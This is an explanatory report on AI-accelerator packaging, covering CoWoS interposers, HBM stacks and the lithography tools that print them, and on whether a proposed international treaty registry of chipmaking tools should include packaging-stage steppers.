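# Packaging-stage lithography and the scope of a treaty registry of chipmaking tools

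## How an AI accelerator is assembled and what a tool registry would record

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of machine learning. Data centres install thousands of them to train and run AI models. Each accelerator, which buyers call a chip, is a package of several pieces of silicon from different factories, mounted close together and wired to one another. Chipmakers use lithography, which is printing with light, to form the circuits on that silicon and most of the fine wiring between the pieces.

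Several proposed international agreements on AI would track accelerators so that nobody could secretly gather enough of them to build a prohibited system. Some would also list the machines that make accelerators. Such a list would naturally start with the machines that print transistors, because hardly anyone can build them. But an accelerator goes through lithography again, on far coarser machines, when a packaging plant joins the processor to its memory. Whether a treaty should list those machines too depends on how the factories work.

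### From wafer to finished package

AMD's MI300X accelerator is a good example because it is assembled from many dies. A die is a rectangular piece cut from a wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory prints many copies of a circuit. According to TechInsights' *AMD MI300 Family Adopts 3D Packaging*, eight compute dies sit on top of four dies that hold cache and handle input and output, and a layer of silicon wiring connects these to eight stacks of memory.

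The dies that do the computing are called logic dies. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors for other firms, prints the MI300X's compute dies in its 5-nanometre process and the dies beneath them in its 6-nanometre process. These names refer to generations of technology and no longer give the size of any particular feature. A factory that prints circuits into wafers is called a fab, and all the steps in that printing are called the front end.

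The accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which stack memory dies on top of a base die. Small metal contacts called bumps join each die to the next. Signals travel up and down the stack along through-silicon vias (TSVs), which Counterpoint Research describes as short vertical columns running through the silicon. This path is shorter than one around the edge of the die.

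Logic and memory have to exchange data over a very large number of short wires. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough of them into the space, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains, so the leading accelerators use an interposer, a thin layer of wiring that lies under the logic dies and the HBM and carries signals between them. In the common version, the interposer is a piece of silicon with wires but no working transistors, which SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion* calls "passive".

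TSMC calls its process CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, after the order of assembly. TSMC first bonds the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side onto interposers that have not yet been cut from their wafer. It then forms larger bumps on the underside and cuts the wafer into separate units. In the last step WikiChip lists, it bonds each unit to a package substrate, which spreads the connections far enough apart to fit an ordinary circuit board. The details vary by design. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, uses a variant called CoWoS-L to connect two very large processor dies, according to TVBS News.

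Packaging plants want dies that have passed a test before they are mounted, which AnySilicon's account of CoWoS-L calls known good dies. This early test is close to an economic necessity, because a faulty logic die found only after bonding can mean scrapping all the memory packaged with it. Epoch AI estimates that this memory, HBM, made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading accelerators at the end of 2025. The plant tests the whole package again at the end, and packages that pass go to a server maker.

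The packaging stage covers everything from joining finished dies onwards, including connecting them to a circuit board. Some companies, called OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), do this work for others without running a front-end fab. The boundary between the front-end and packaging stages is not sharp. A silicon interposer starts as a wafer and is wired in much the same way as a processor, and the TSVs in an HBM stack run through dies made in a memory fab.

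### Printing with light

ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for lithography systems, describes such a system in *Lithography principles* as essentially a projector. The steps before and after projection follow a fixed order, which Chris Mack sets out in a field guide to lithography.

Lithography begins when a machine spins photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, across the wafer and bakes it into a firm film. The lithography tool aligns the wafer using marks from earlier layers, then shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image and focus it on the resist. The wafer then shifts so the tool can print the next copy of the pattern, in an area called a field, until the wafer is full. A stepper exposes each field in one flash, while a scanner sweeps a slit of light across it.

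After a second bake, a chemical developer washes away the resist that the light altered or, with the opposite kind of resist, the part that the light missed. The remaining resist serves as a stencil. Other machines etch the material under the gaps or fill the gaps with metal, and the fab then strips off the leftover resist to finish one patterned layer. A modern 7-nanometre logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres in the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026).

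How fine a pattern the projector can print follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

R = k1 × λ / NA

R is the size of the smallest feature, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the optics can collect. k1 covers most other influences on that size, such as the resist and how the tool lights the mask. Engineers can lower k1 with effort, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

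ASML sells the *TWINSCAN XT:260* scanner for packaging, among other uses. It works with i-line light (ultraviolet at 365 nanometres) and a lens with an NA of up to 0.35, and can reach a resolution of 400 nanometres. Those figures imply a k1 of about 0.38, since 0.38 × 365 / 0.35 is roughly 400.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the most widely used EUV machines have an NA of 0.33. With k1 unchanged, the formula gives 0.38 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 16 nanometres, which is some 25 times finer than the packaging tool's resolution. Nearly all of the difference comes from the wavelength, because the two machines have almost the same NA. Tuning will not make the packaging tool capable of printing leading-edge transistors, because even at the k1 limit of 0.25 it could print nothing smaller than about 260 nanometres in a single exposure.

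Packaging rarely needs anything finer. Packaging-stage lithography here means the patterning of interposers, bumps, TSVs and redistribution layers (metal wiring, usually set in a polymer, that moves connections from one place or spacing to another). The features range from about 0.4 micrometres (the XT:260's 400 nanometres) to several micrometres, and most steppers that print them use i-line light.

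### Bottlenecks, chokepoints and coverage gaps

A bottleneck is the step whose capacity limits total output at a given time, while a chokepoint is a step or input with so few suppliers that someone can monitor or withhold it. The difference matters a good deal for a treaty, but writers on chip supply tend to use the two words interchangeably. Epoch AI, for example, applies both to CoWoS capacity.

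Suppose a packaging plant has all the dies, memory and interposers it can use, but too few ovens for curing the resin around finished packages. The ovens are the bottleneck, and with ten per cent more of them the plant would ship ten per cent more accelerators. But if thirty firms in a dozen countries sell suitable ovens, no government could control accelerator production by refusing to export them. A treaty body that tried to list every such oven would also have to track suppliers outside the chip industry, such as those that serve bakeries. Once the plant buys more ovens, some other step becomes the bottleneck.

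ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, which makes them one of the clearest chokepoints in industry. Yet Epoch AI judged that advanced logic constrained accelerator production less than packaging or memory did in 2024 and 2025, partly because accelerator designers could outbid phone and PC makers for wafers.

A third term, coverage gap, means accelerator production that could take place without showing up in a given registry, so the gap depends on that registry's scope. For example, Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 of its Ascend accelerators in 2025, and the American Enterprise Institute paper traces most of them to a stock of wafers that TSMC had fabricated and that reached China before US sanctions took effect. A complete list of the lithography scanners in China would have missed the printing of those wafers, because it happened in another country and in earlier years. A worldwide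 list would have included TSMC's machines, but not the movement of the wafers to China.

### What an entry would contain

The closest model for a tool registry is a register of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which each country would report the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its larger clusters of AI chips, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also applies a reporting duty to the machines that make cutting-edge AI chips, covering their locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers.

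A front-end scanner registry is a treaty record of the machines that print circuits into wafers. Each entry would give the scanner's maker, model and serial number; its wavelength, aperture and hourly output; the building where it stands; its owner, and its operator if different; and its condition (running, in storage, under repair or dismantled). The entry would also list moves, upgrades and service visits. In the chip register, Scher and colleagues treat a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. The same rule for scanners would stop an owner from reporting a machine as scrapped and then setting it up again somewhere else.

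Scher and colleagues give lifespan as a reason for a treaty to list chipmaking machines as well as chips. An accelerator is useful for a few years, but the equipment that makes it can keep producing for many, so a country could join a treaty, build up its factories and then leave. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that tracking equipment would strengthen controls on fabs as the amount of computing needed to break an agreement falls.

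A list of machines also allows a check on declared output. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could use the number of lithography machines at a site to bound how many chips it can make. The American Enterprise Institute's figures allow a rough estimate. One of ASML's immersion scanners, which print with 193-nanometre light through a film of water, can expose wafers at most 2.4 million times a year. A 7-nanometre chip made on such machines has about a dozen critical layers that need two to four exposures each, for a total of about 24 to 48. A machine that did nothing else could therefore finish those layers on 50,000 to 100,000 wafers a year. Real output would be lower because machines stop for maintenance, but inspectors could still use the estimate as an upper limit.

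Treaty designers start with front-end scanners because few companies make them and few machines are sold each year. ASML ships every EUV machine and about 90 per cent of immersion scanners. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* names only three other producers, Nikon and Canon of Japan and SMEE of China. ASML (2026) reported sales of 300 new and 27 used lithography systems of all types for 2025, so a year's additions would be easy to record.

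The machines are also hard to hide. ASML describes an EUV scanner as about the size of a school bus and some 180 tonnes in weight (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). Buyers depend on the maker long after the sale, because EUV machines need constant servicing and immersion scanners need specialist maintenance about every six months. Service and upgrades brought in a quarter of ASML's revenue in 2025.

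ASML already keeps something close to a registry of its EUV machines. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a company document that lists 314 EUV machines in use and 26 out of service, none of them in China. ASML says it can detect any loss of connection across the fleet and that customers cannot move a machine without its help. It circulated the document in Washington after the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asked whether an EUV machine had reached China. American officials remained suspicious, though they have published no evidence that one did. A maker's word evidently does not settle such a dispute between governments, so a treaty registry would also need inspectors who can check the machines in person.

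### The case for registering packaging tools

A registry with this scope would leave out the steppers and scanners that pattern interposers, bumps and redistribution layers. The full case for adding them rests on five premises, which together imply that a treaty body could monitor, and perhaps limit, accelerator production through these tools in a way that front-end scanners do not allow. A more modest case could rest on fewer premises, because a tool might be worth listing if its location revealed a hidden packaging line, even if the tool did not limit production.

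1. Nobody can make interposers or HBM without packaging-stage lithography tools.
2. The tools are few and traceable, so a treaty body could list them and would notice if one moved.
3. Packaging and HBM limit how many accelerators the industry can produce.
4. Lithography, rather than some other step or material, limits how much packaging and HBM the industry can produce.
5. A registry of front-end scanners alone would miss accelerator output that packaging tools make possible.

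## What is patterned on interposers and in high-bandwidth memory, step by step

The first of the five premises is true, because making an interposer or an HBM stack always involves printing patterns on it. But the patterns vary widely in size. The tightest lines in a memory die are about 20 nanometres wide, while some of the copper posts in an interposer are 50 micrometres across, about 2,500 times as wide. Factories use very different machines for the two, so what a registry would record depends on which tool prints which layer.

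TSMC sells three versions of CoWoS, which differ mainly in the interposer. CoWoS-S uses one large piece of silicon. CoWoS-R uses redistribution layers (RDLs) with no silicon. CoWoS-L sets small silicon bridges in a sheet of moulding resin and adds RDLs above and below them.

### A silicon interposer, from blank wafer to bumps

A CoWoS-S interposer starts as a plain 300-millimetre silicon wafer, and the fab makes the vertical connections first. *Redistribution Layers (RDLs) for 2.5D/3D IC Integration* describes the steps. The fab covers the wafer with silicon dioxide, adds photoresist and exposes a pattern of small openings. One etch cuts through the oxide in each opening, and a second cuts a deep hole into the silicon underneath. The fab then strips the resist, lines the hole with more oxide as insulation, and adds a thin film of titanium or tantalum followed by one of copper. Electroplating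 fills the hole with copper. Finally, the fab heats the wafer at 400°C for half an hour and polishes off the copper left on the surface.

Only one of those steps uses a lithography tool, and the patterning is undemanding. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lightmatter, a company that makes optical links for chips, has shown an interposer with TSVs 10 micrometres wide and 126 micrometres deep. An i-line scanner can resolve features 25 times narrower than that. The hard part is etching a hole more than twelve times as deep as it is wide and then filling it without gaps.

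At this point the holes stop partway down, so engineers call them blind vias. The fab may also etch deep trenches into the silicon and turn them into capacitors, which steady the supply voltage close to the dies. The capacitors need further exposures.

The fab next builds the wiring that runs across the interposer, using a method called damascene. It etches trenches into a glass-like insulator, fills them with copper and polishes the surface flat. In the usual variant, dual damascene, the fab fills the trenches and the short vias beneath them at the same time but patterns them in separate exposures, so each layer of wiring takes about two exposures.

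TSMC has published different figures for the width of these wires. *TSMC Packaging Technologies for Chiplets and 3D* (Yu, 2021) gives 0.4 micrometres for both the lines in a silicon bridge and the gaps between them. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* (Hu, Liang and colleagues) gives a minimum of 0.8 micrometres for the finer of two bridge designs. According to TSMC's current product page, *CoWoS*, the bridges use the same metal types and spacings as full silicon interposers, so 0.4 to 0.8 micrometres is a fair range for both.

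The number of metal layers in an interposer is rising. *Heterogeneous Integration Using Organic Interposer Technology* (2020) describes a standard silicon interposer as about 100 micrometres thick, with two to four copper layers. A year later, Yu's slides showed a much larger interposer with five layers of thick metal. Samsung has since proposed eight layers for HBM4E, the memory generation due in 2027, and Ahmad and colleagues note that this is 20 per cent fewer than the design would otherwise have needed. More layers mean more exposures for each interposer, even if the lines get no finer.

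The wafer is still far too thick for the copper in the blind vias to reach the back. According to WikiChip, TSMC first bonds the dies to the front, then grinds down the back until the vias show. Lightmatter's interposer ended up 118 micrometres thick, slightly less than the depth of its vias, as expected from grinding until they show.

Another company can take over at this point. Amkor, a large American OSAT, does not form TSVs in foundry wafers. The process described in Amkor (2018) starts with wafers that already contain blind vias. The company thins the wafer, exposes the copper, insulates and polishes the back, adds copper wiring there if the design calls for it, and plates the bumps. So the front and back of one interposer can go through lithography tools belonging to different firms, possibly in different countries.

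Micro-bumps join the dies to the top of the interposer and have a pitch (centre-to-centre spacing) of around 30 to 60 micrometres, according to Hu and colleagues. Chip Scale Review (2022) gives a pitch of about 130 micrometres for the larger C4 bumps on the underside. Lecture slides from CIHLab (2025) give the steps for making a bump. The plant patterns a polymer layer to leave openings over the contacts and deposits a thin base of metal. It then patterns a coat of photoresist, plates metal into the gaps, strips the resist and etches away the exposed base. A layer of bumps thus takes two exposures, both at sizes that any packaging stepper can print.

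None of this requires an advanced scanner. Hu and colleagues say the interposer is made in a wafer fab, and Chip Scale Review says the work uses traditional chipmaking processes. But i-line steppers from ASML and Canon have been widely used for CoWoS and similar packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML launches revolutionary lithography scanner for advanced 3D packaging*. I-line light can print lines of 0.4 micrometres, though that is close to its limit. A chipmaker could therefore print the same interposer on an old scanner that also prints chips, which a front-end registry would list, or on a stepper bought for packaging, which it would leave out.

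### When the interposer is larger than the exposure field

A standard scanner can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once. Packaging engineers use this area as a unit called a reticle, which is another word for a mask. Hu and colleagues set it at about 830 square millimetres, from a usable field of 25.52 by 32.52 millimetres. The limit follows from the optics. Most scanners shrink the mask pattern fourfold, so filling the field already takes a pattern of 104 by 132 millimetres, and the machine accepts masks of only one size.

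Almost any single die needs only one reticle, but an interposer that holds several processor dies and eight HBM stacks needs about three. The fab makes such an interposer by stitching, which means printing neighbouring fields from separate masks and joining the wires where the fields meet.

The number of exposures depends on the interposer's shape as well as its area. Hu and colleagues built a test interposer measuring 43 by 58 millimetres, or about 2,500 square millimetres, which is three reticles by area. Because it is both too wide and too long for one field, a standard scanner would need two fields in each direction, or four exposures for every patterned layer. TSMC used four masks to reach this size with CoWoS-S.

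Stitching works only if the two halves of each wire meet. Chip Scale Review (2024) describes an experiment with a packaging stepper whose field measured 44 by 26.7 millimetres. The engineers joined two fields to print an organic interposer of 52 by 44 millimetres, with copper lines 2 micrometres wide. They kept the misalignment between the masks below 0.2 micrometres, and the lines narrowed slightly at the join but still conducted well. An error of 0.2 micrometres is a tenth of the width of these lines, but it would be half the width of a 0.4-micrometre line and leave much less copper in contact. *Fine Pitch Line/Space Lithography for Large Area Package with Multi-Field Stitching* (Ho, Yen and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless shows a stitching process for 1-micrometre lines on packaging steppers.

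The process also reduces throughput. Hu and colleagues warn of a heavy loss beyond four masks and of growing difficulty controlling errors at the field boundaries. Large interposers have a second problem, unrelated to lithography, which is that few fit on a wafer and a single defect can ruin one. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so it can hold at most 28 interposers of 2,500 square millimetres, and in practice fewer because rectangles do not fill a circle. TSMC now offers silicon interposers of up to 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 square millimetres, and recommends CoWoS-R or CoWoS-L for anything larger.

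The alternative to stitching is a tool with a wider field. ASML's i-line packaging scanner shrinks the mask pattern by a factor of two instead of four, so a mask of the same size covers twice the length and width. Fudzilla gives the field as 52 by 66 millimetres, or 3,432 square millimetres. The 43-by-58-millimetre interposer fits inside it, so each layer needs one exposure instead of the four needed on a standard scanner. *ASML takes a first step in back-end semicon* (Raaijmakers, 2025) reports that ASML intends the machine mainly for interposers.

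Other toolmakers have patterned larger fields, though at slightly coarser sizes. Ahmad and colleagues report that Ushio, a Japanese company, printed 1.5-micrometre lines across a field the size of 18 reticles without stitching, and covered a 510 by 515 millimetre panel in 16 exposures. Semiconductor Engineering's *Precision Patterning Options Emerge For Advanced Packaging* notes that very large packages on such panels may still need stitching.

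A wide field is a reason to prefer a packaging tool to a front-end scanner for this work, but large interposers can be made without one. TSMC was stitching interposers the size of three reticles years before ASML's wide-field scanner reached customers.

### Interposers without silicon

The CoWoS-R interposer is a stack of copper wires in polymer, with no TSVs or damascene wiring. TSMC has produced it in volume since 2023, with lines and gaps at least 2 micrometres wide.

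Chip Scale Review's article describes how engineers built a similar interposer for research. They coated a temporary, transparent carrier wafer with a photodielectric, a light-sensitive polymer that stays in the finished product as insulation. Exposing and developing this polymer opens the vias directly, so the via layer needs no separate etch. The openings were 3 micrometres wide.

The engineers then made the wires by the semi-additive process. The plant deposits a thin film of copper, covers it with photoresist and exposes the wire pattern. It plates copper into the gaps in the resist, strips the resist and etches away the thin film between the wires. Unlike damascene, this process doesn't require cutting trenches for the copper or polishing it.

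The research interposer had six layers. With one exposure for the vias and one for the wires per layer, it needed about twelve patterning steps before any bumps, and stitching two fields together doubled the exposures to about 24 per interposer. Once the wiring was complete, the engineers attached twelve dies with micro-bumps and sealed them in resin. They then separated the interposers, added solder bumps to the other side and mounted each one on an organic substrate. No step involved grinding silicon to reach buried vias.

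With wires and gaps each 2 micrometres wide, one layer holds 250 wires per millimetre, compared with 1,250 for silicon wiring at 0.4 micrometres. Designers make up some of the difference by adding layers. TSMC and GUC, a Taiwanese chip-design company, have shown a CoWoS-R design with eight layers. Ahmad and colleagues describe eight as the likely near-term limit. Six of the layers carry signals at 2 micrometres and the seventh delivers power.

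Lines in redistribution layers shrank from about 10 micrometres in 2015 to 2 micrometres today, and the industry's next target is 1 micrometre. To reach it, several companies are moving from the semi-additive process to damascene with polishing, so organic interposers with lines below 2 micrometres are starting to be made with wafer-fab methods. Manufacturers can still print these lines with i-line light.

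### Silicon bridges in a resin sheet

CoWoS-L uses fine silicon wiring only where two dies need to exchange a lot of data. This wiring is in a bridge, a small piece of silicon under the edges of neighbouring dies. Hu and colleagues describe two ways of making a bridge, both of which start with TSVs and one layer of damascene copper on a 300-millimetre wafer. The fab then continues with dual damascene at 0.8 micrometres for the finer bridge, or changes to polymer and semi-additive copper with 2-micrometre lines for the coarser one.

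TSMC builds the interposer on a separate carrier wafer. It forms tall copper posts on the carrier, places tested bridges between them, fills the spaces with moulding resin, and polishes the surface until the posts and bridges are level. It then adds a redistribution layer on top to connect them to the micro-bumps. After bonding the processor and memory dies, TSMC adds another redistribution layer to the underside, followed by the C4 bumps.

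The posts carry power and signals straight through the resin. *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, by Hou, Lee and colleagues, describes a related TSMC design whose posts are 50 micrometres in diameter, with a pitch of 100 micrometres. The design has six redistribution layers on the underside instead of one, with lines 11 micrometres wide, and places 18 bridges beneath six processor dies and twelve HBM stacks. TSMC built it only as mechanical samples, to check that such a large package would stay flat and survive heating. The design suggests that the extra printing needed as packages grow is mostly in coarse layers.

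Small bridges solve the yield problem of large silicon interposers, because TSMC can test each bridge and discard the bad ones before assembly. Hu and colleagues also count the absence of mask stitching as an advantage. This is true of the bridges, since one scanner field holds many of them. But the redistribution layers still span the whole interposer, which at 43 by 58 millimetres is too large for an ordinary scanner field. The plant must either use a wide-field tool for these layers or join wires across fields, which is much easier at the width of these wires than at 0.4 micrometres.

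CoWoS-L therefore uses two kinds of lithography to make one interposer. A wafer fab prints the bridges, perhaps months earlier, and the rest is packaging work. TSMC notes that the same bridge can be used in several products. Intel divides the work similarly with EMIB, its own bridge technology, which embeds the silicon in the package substrate. The newest version of EMIB has ten metal layers in each bridge, and Ahmad and colleagues expect Google to use it for a coming generation of accelerators.

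### The memory dies in an HBM stack

The hardest printing in HBM is done before the dies are stacked. The memory dies are DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor. Two crossing sets of wires, the word lines and the bit lines, select a capacitor to read or write. TechInsights' *SK hynix H5CGD8MHBD-X021 D1a EUV 24Gb DDR5 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* reports a bit-line pitch of 44.5 nanometres and a word-line pitch of 39.5. If the lines are as wide as the gaps between them, the bit lines are about 22 nanometres wide and the word lines about 20.

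Under the Rayleigh criterion, an immersion scanner with a numerical aperture of 1.35 can print lines no finer than about 36 nanometres in one exposure (0.25 × 193 / 1.35, where 0.25 is the k1 limit). For finer patterns, a memory maker must use several exposures and etches, or EUV.

SK hynix has increased its use of EUV over three generations of DRAM. TweakTown's *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers*, which draws on a Korean trade publication, reports one EUV layer in the company's fourth generation of "10-nanometre-class" DRAM (1a), four in the fifth (1b) and at least five in the sixth (1c). TechInsights found EUV patterns in both the first metal wiring and the pads beneath the capacitors of a 1a die. The two accounts agree if a single exposure prints both patterns.

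These dies also go into HBM. SK hynix builds its HBM4 from 1b DRAM, according to DIGITIMES, and Samsung uses 1c, according to TrendForce. TrendForce's *SK hynix 1c DRAM Reportedly to Overtake 1b as Main Process* (2026) reports that SK hynix is preparing 1c for HBM4E, with mass production planned for 2027.

However, HBM can be made without EUV. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, expected CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, to begin mass production of the older HBM2 in 2025. ASML's list shows no EUV machine in China, so CXMT must be relying on immersion and older scanners. A registry limited to EUV machines would contain none of the tools used to make that memory.

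### Vias, thinning and bumps in the stack

Turning a DRAM wafer into an HBM wafer adds only about 19 steps to the roughly 700 for ordinary DRAM, according to *HBM* by Applied Materials, which sells much of the equipment. Ten steps on the front of the wafer make the TSVs and the small pillars that will connect to the next die. Nine on the back expose the TSVs and form another set of pillars. The count covers steps that add, remove or alter material, so it leaves out most of the lithography that goes with them.

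Where the lithography for TSVs takes place depends on when they are made. Other lecture slides from CIHLab (2025) call TSVs via-first if they are made before the transistors, via-middle if they are made between the transistors and the last of the wiring, and via-last if they are made after the wafer is complete. According to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), SK hynix etches the holes and fills them with copper before it completes the metal wiring, so its method is via-middle. The exposure that sets the position of every TSV therefore happens in the memory fab, which also houses the scanners that print the DRAM.

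That exposure needs far less resolution than those scanners provide. Applied Materials gave 5 micrometres as the standard TSV diameter and expected the next generation to shrink to 3 micrometres or less. *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* (An and Zhao, 2026) describes equipment that plates copper into holes narrower than 3 micrometres and more than ten times as deep as they are wide. Even these holes are seven times wider than the smallest features an i-line packaging scanner can print.

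After finishing the front, the memory maker bonds the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds down the back. TrendForce gives a finished thickness of 30 to 50 micrometres for each die, thinner than a human hair. The maker then etches the back to expose the ends of the TSVs, and forms bumps on the back as well as the front. The top die in the stack has nothing above it, so it needs no TSVs and has bumps on one side only. Lithography on the back is difficult because the new pattern must line up with one on the other side of a thin wafer that tends to bend.

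The plant then cuts the wafers into dies and stacks the dies, joining their bumps with heat and sometimes pressure. It fills the gaps between the dies with resin or a film and tests the finished stack. None of these steps uses a lithography tool.

An HBM3 stack had to be no more than 720 micrometres high, but the standards body JEDEC allows 775 for HBM4, which is also the thickness of an unthinned silicon wafer. Sixteen memory dies of 30 micrometres each take up 480 of those, leaving less than 300 for the base die, the thicker top die and all the gaps. According to ServeTheHome, SK hynix had twelve-high HBM4 in production in 2026 and was still qualifying the sixteen-high version. Each HBM4 stack contains more than 20,000 TSVs and has 16,148 micro-bumps on its base.

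Sources disagree on how closely HBM4's bumps are spaced. Micro-bumps in HBM have long had a pitch of about 40 micrometres, and Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* gives 10 micrometres for HBM4. That figure is hard to reconcile with what SK hynix said at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference: its current bonding method, which it was already using to produce HBM4, cannot go below 18 micrometres. A pitch between 18 and 40 micrometres seems more likely. The difference matters little for lithography, because an i-line stepper could print bumps at any of these spacings. Hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly without bumps, would bring finer patterns, but An and Zhao confirm that leading HBM still uses micro-bumps.

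### The base die moves to a logic fab

The base die sits at the bottom of each stack and passes data between the memory dies and the processor. Up to HBM3E, memory makers produced it in a DRAM process. According to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026), HBM4's base die is instead made in a logic process, the kind used for processors, and HBM4 has 2,048 data connections, twice as many as HBM3.

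One reason is that so many connections are close to impossible to route in a DRAM process, according to Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup*. The SK hynix 1a die has only five metal layers, far fewer than an advanced processor. A logic process also leaves room on the base die for other functions, such as the memory controller, which normally sits on the processor.

SK hynix buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, which makes them in a 12-nanometre process. Samsung uses its own foundry. TSMC also offers a 5-nanometre version, which has 39 per cent of the area of the 12-nanometre one and uses 35 per cent of the power at the same speed, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Readies Next-Gen HBM4 Base Dies, Built on 12nm and 5nm Nodes*. The tightest layers of a 12-nanometre die need immersion scanners, and a 5-nanometre die needs EUV as well. So the base die has moved from one set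 of front-end scanners to another, and a registry of such machines would cover both.

A more capable base die can also reduce the demands on the interposer. Marvell, an American chip designer, has proposed a base die with a faster connection to the processor, which shortens the wires between them from 6.5 to 1.5 millimetres. Ahmad and colleagues report that Marvell's example uses an organic interposer with nine routing layers at 2 micrometres, instead of a silicon interposer. The designer spends more on front-end lithography to use coarser lithography in the package, so how lithography is divided between the two stages is partly a design choice.

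### Which layers each registry would cover

A treaty's registry of front-end scanners could cover only EUV machines, both EUV and immersion scanners, or every scanner in a front-end fab, including old i-line models.

HBM's most demanding layers fall within all but the narrowest of these. An accelerator with eight twelve-high stacks contains 96 memory dies, and if SK hynix made them for HBM4, each went through an EUV machine about four times. A maker without EUV still needs immersion scanners. But the same scanners also print DRAM for ordinary servers and laptops. An HBM wafer differs in having TSVs and a second set of bumps, and the tools for those are coarse. A list of advanced scanners would therefore show who can make the memory dies but not how many of them end up in HBM.

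Interposers, by contrast, don't need immersion or EUV lithography for any layer in any of the three CoWoS versions. A company can print every layer of a CoWoS-R interposer on i-line packaging steppers, in a plant with no front-end scanner. For CoWoS-S and the bridges in CoWoS-L, whether the registry covers the tool depends on which machine the company chooses. The widest registry would list an old scanner on a chip production line but not a packaging stepper in the next building, even if both make the same product.

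The table lists the main layers. "Depends" marks layers that a company could print on either a front-end scanner or a packaging tool. Where no source names the tool for a layer, the entry is inferred from the size of the layer's features.

| Patterned layer | Feature size | Usual tool | EUV only | EUV and immersion | All front-end scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightest layers of HBM memory dies | Lines of about 20 nm | EUV or immersion scanner | Partly | Yes | Yes |
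| HBM4 base die | 12 nm- or 5 nm-class logic | Immersion scanner, plus EUV at 5 nm | 5 nm version only | Yes | Yes |
| TSVs in HBM memory dies | 3–5 µm wide | i-line or other older tool in the memory fab | No | No | Usually |
| Back-side bumps on HBM memory dies | Pitch of about 18–40 µm | i-line stepper | No | No | Depends |
| Wiring in silicon interposers and fine bridges | Lines of 0.4–0.8 µm | i-line or other older scanner or stepper | No | No | Depends |
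| TSVs in silicon interposers | About 10 µm wide | i-line or other older scanner or stepper | No | No | Depends |
| Redistribution layers in CoWoS-R | Lines of 2 µm, vias of about 3 µm | i-line packaging stepper | No | No | No |
| Back-side redistribution layers in TSMC's enlarged CoWoS-L design | Lines of 11 µm | i-line packaging stepper or wide-field tool | No | No | No |
| Copper posts through the resin in CoWoS-L | About 50 µm wide | i-line packaging stepper | No | No | No |
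| Micro-bumps between dies and interposer | Pitch of 30–60 µm | i-line packaging stepper | No | No | Depends |
| C4 bumps under the interposer | Pitch of about 130 µm | i-line packaging stepper | No | No | No |

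## The lithography tools used in packaging and who makes them

The second premise, that packaging tools are few and traceable, holds fairly well for the most capable kinds of new machines, because a handful of companies make them. It does not hold for packaging tools as a whole, since older machines can do much of the same work, Chinese companies sell their own tools, and no public count of packaging tools exists.

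### Steppers built for packaging

The best-known packaging stepper is Canon's FPA-5520iV, an i-line machine that prints on 300-millimetre wafers and shrinks the mask pattern by a factor of two. Canon (2026) calls its packaging equipment the industry standard and reports a large rise in sales of it in 2025.

Canon gives the lens a small numerical aperture, at most 0.24. A larger one would print finer lines but would reduce the depth of focus, which is how far the resist can sit from the ideal plane before the image blurs. The depth is roughly:

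depth of focus = λ / NA²

The Canon lens has a depth of focus of about 6.3 micrometres (365 nm / 0.24²), compared with about 0.12 micrometres for an EUV machine with an NA of 0.33. Packaging plants need the extra depth because they often use thick resist on wafers that bend. On the newest version of the stepper, an operator can reduce the NA to 0.12, which increases the depth to about 25 micrometres but means the stepper can't print lines as fine.

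Many of these wafers are "reconstituted", meaning the plant has set finished dies side by side in resin to form a new disc. Moulding tends to warp the disc and shift the dies. According to Canon's *FPA-5520iV / HR Option / LF Option / LF2 Option*, the stepper flattens the disc with strong suction and locates shifted dies with an alignment scope that has twice the previous model's field of view.

The basic version of Canon's machine prints lines 1.5 micrometres wide, and the HR option of 2018 reduced this to 0.8. The LF option of 2021 doubled the exposure field to 52 by 68 millimetres, and the LF2 option of 2022 combined that field with the 0.8-micrometre resolution. TSMC's three-reticle test interposer would fit inside that field. Canon (2022) says that four adjoining exposures can cover 100 by 100 millimetres, the area of almost twelve reticles. Wires meet across the joins only if the lens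 distorts the image very little, and LF2 has less than a quarter of its predecessor's distortion.

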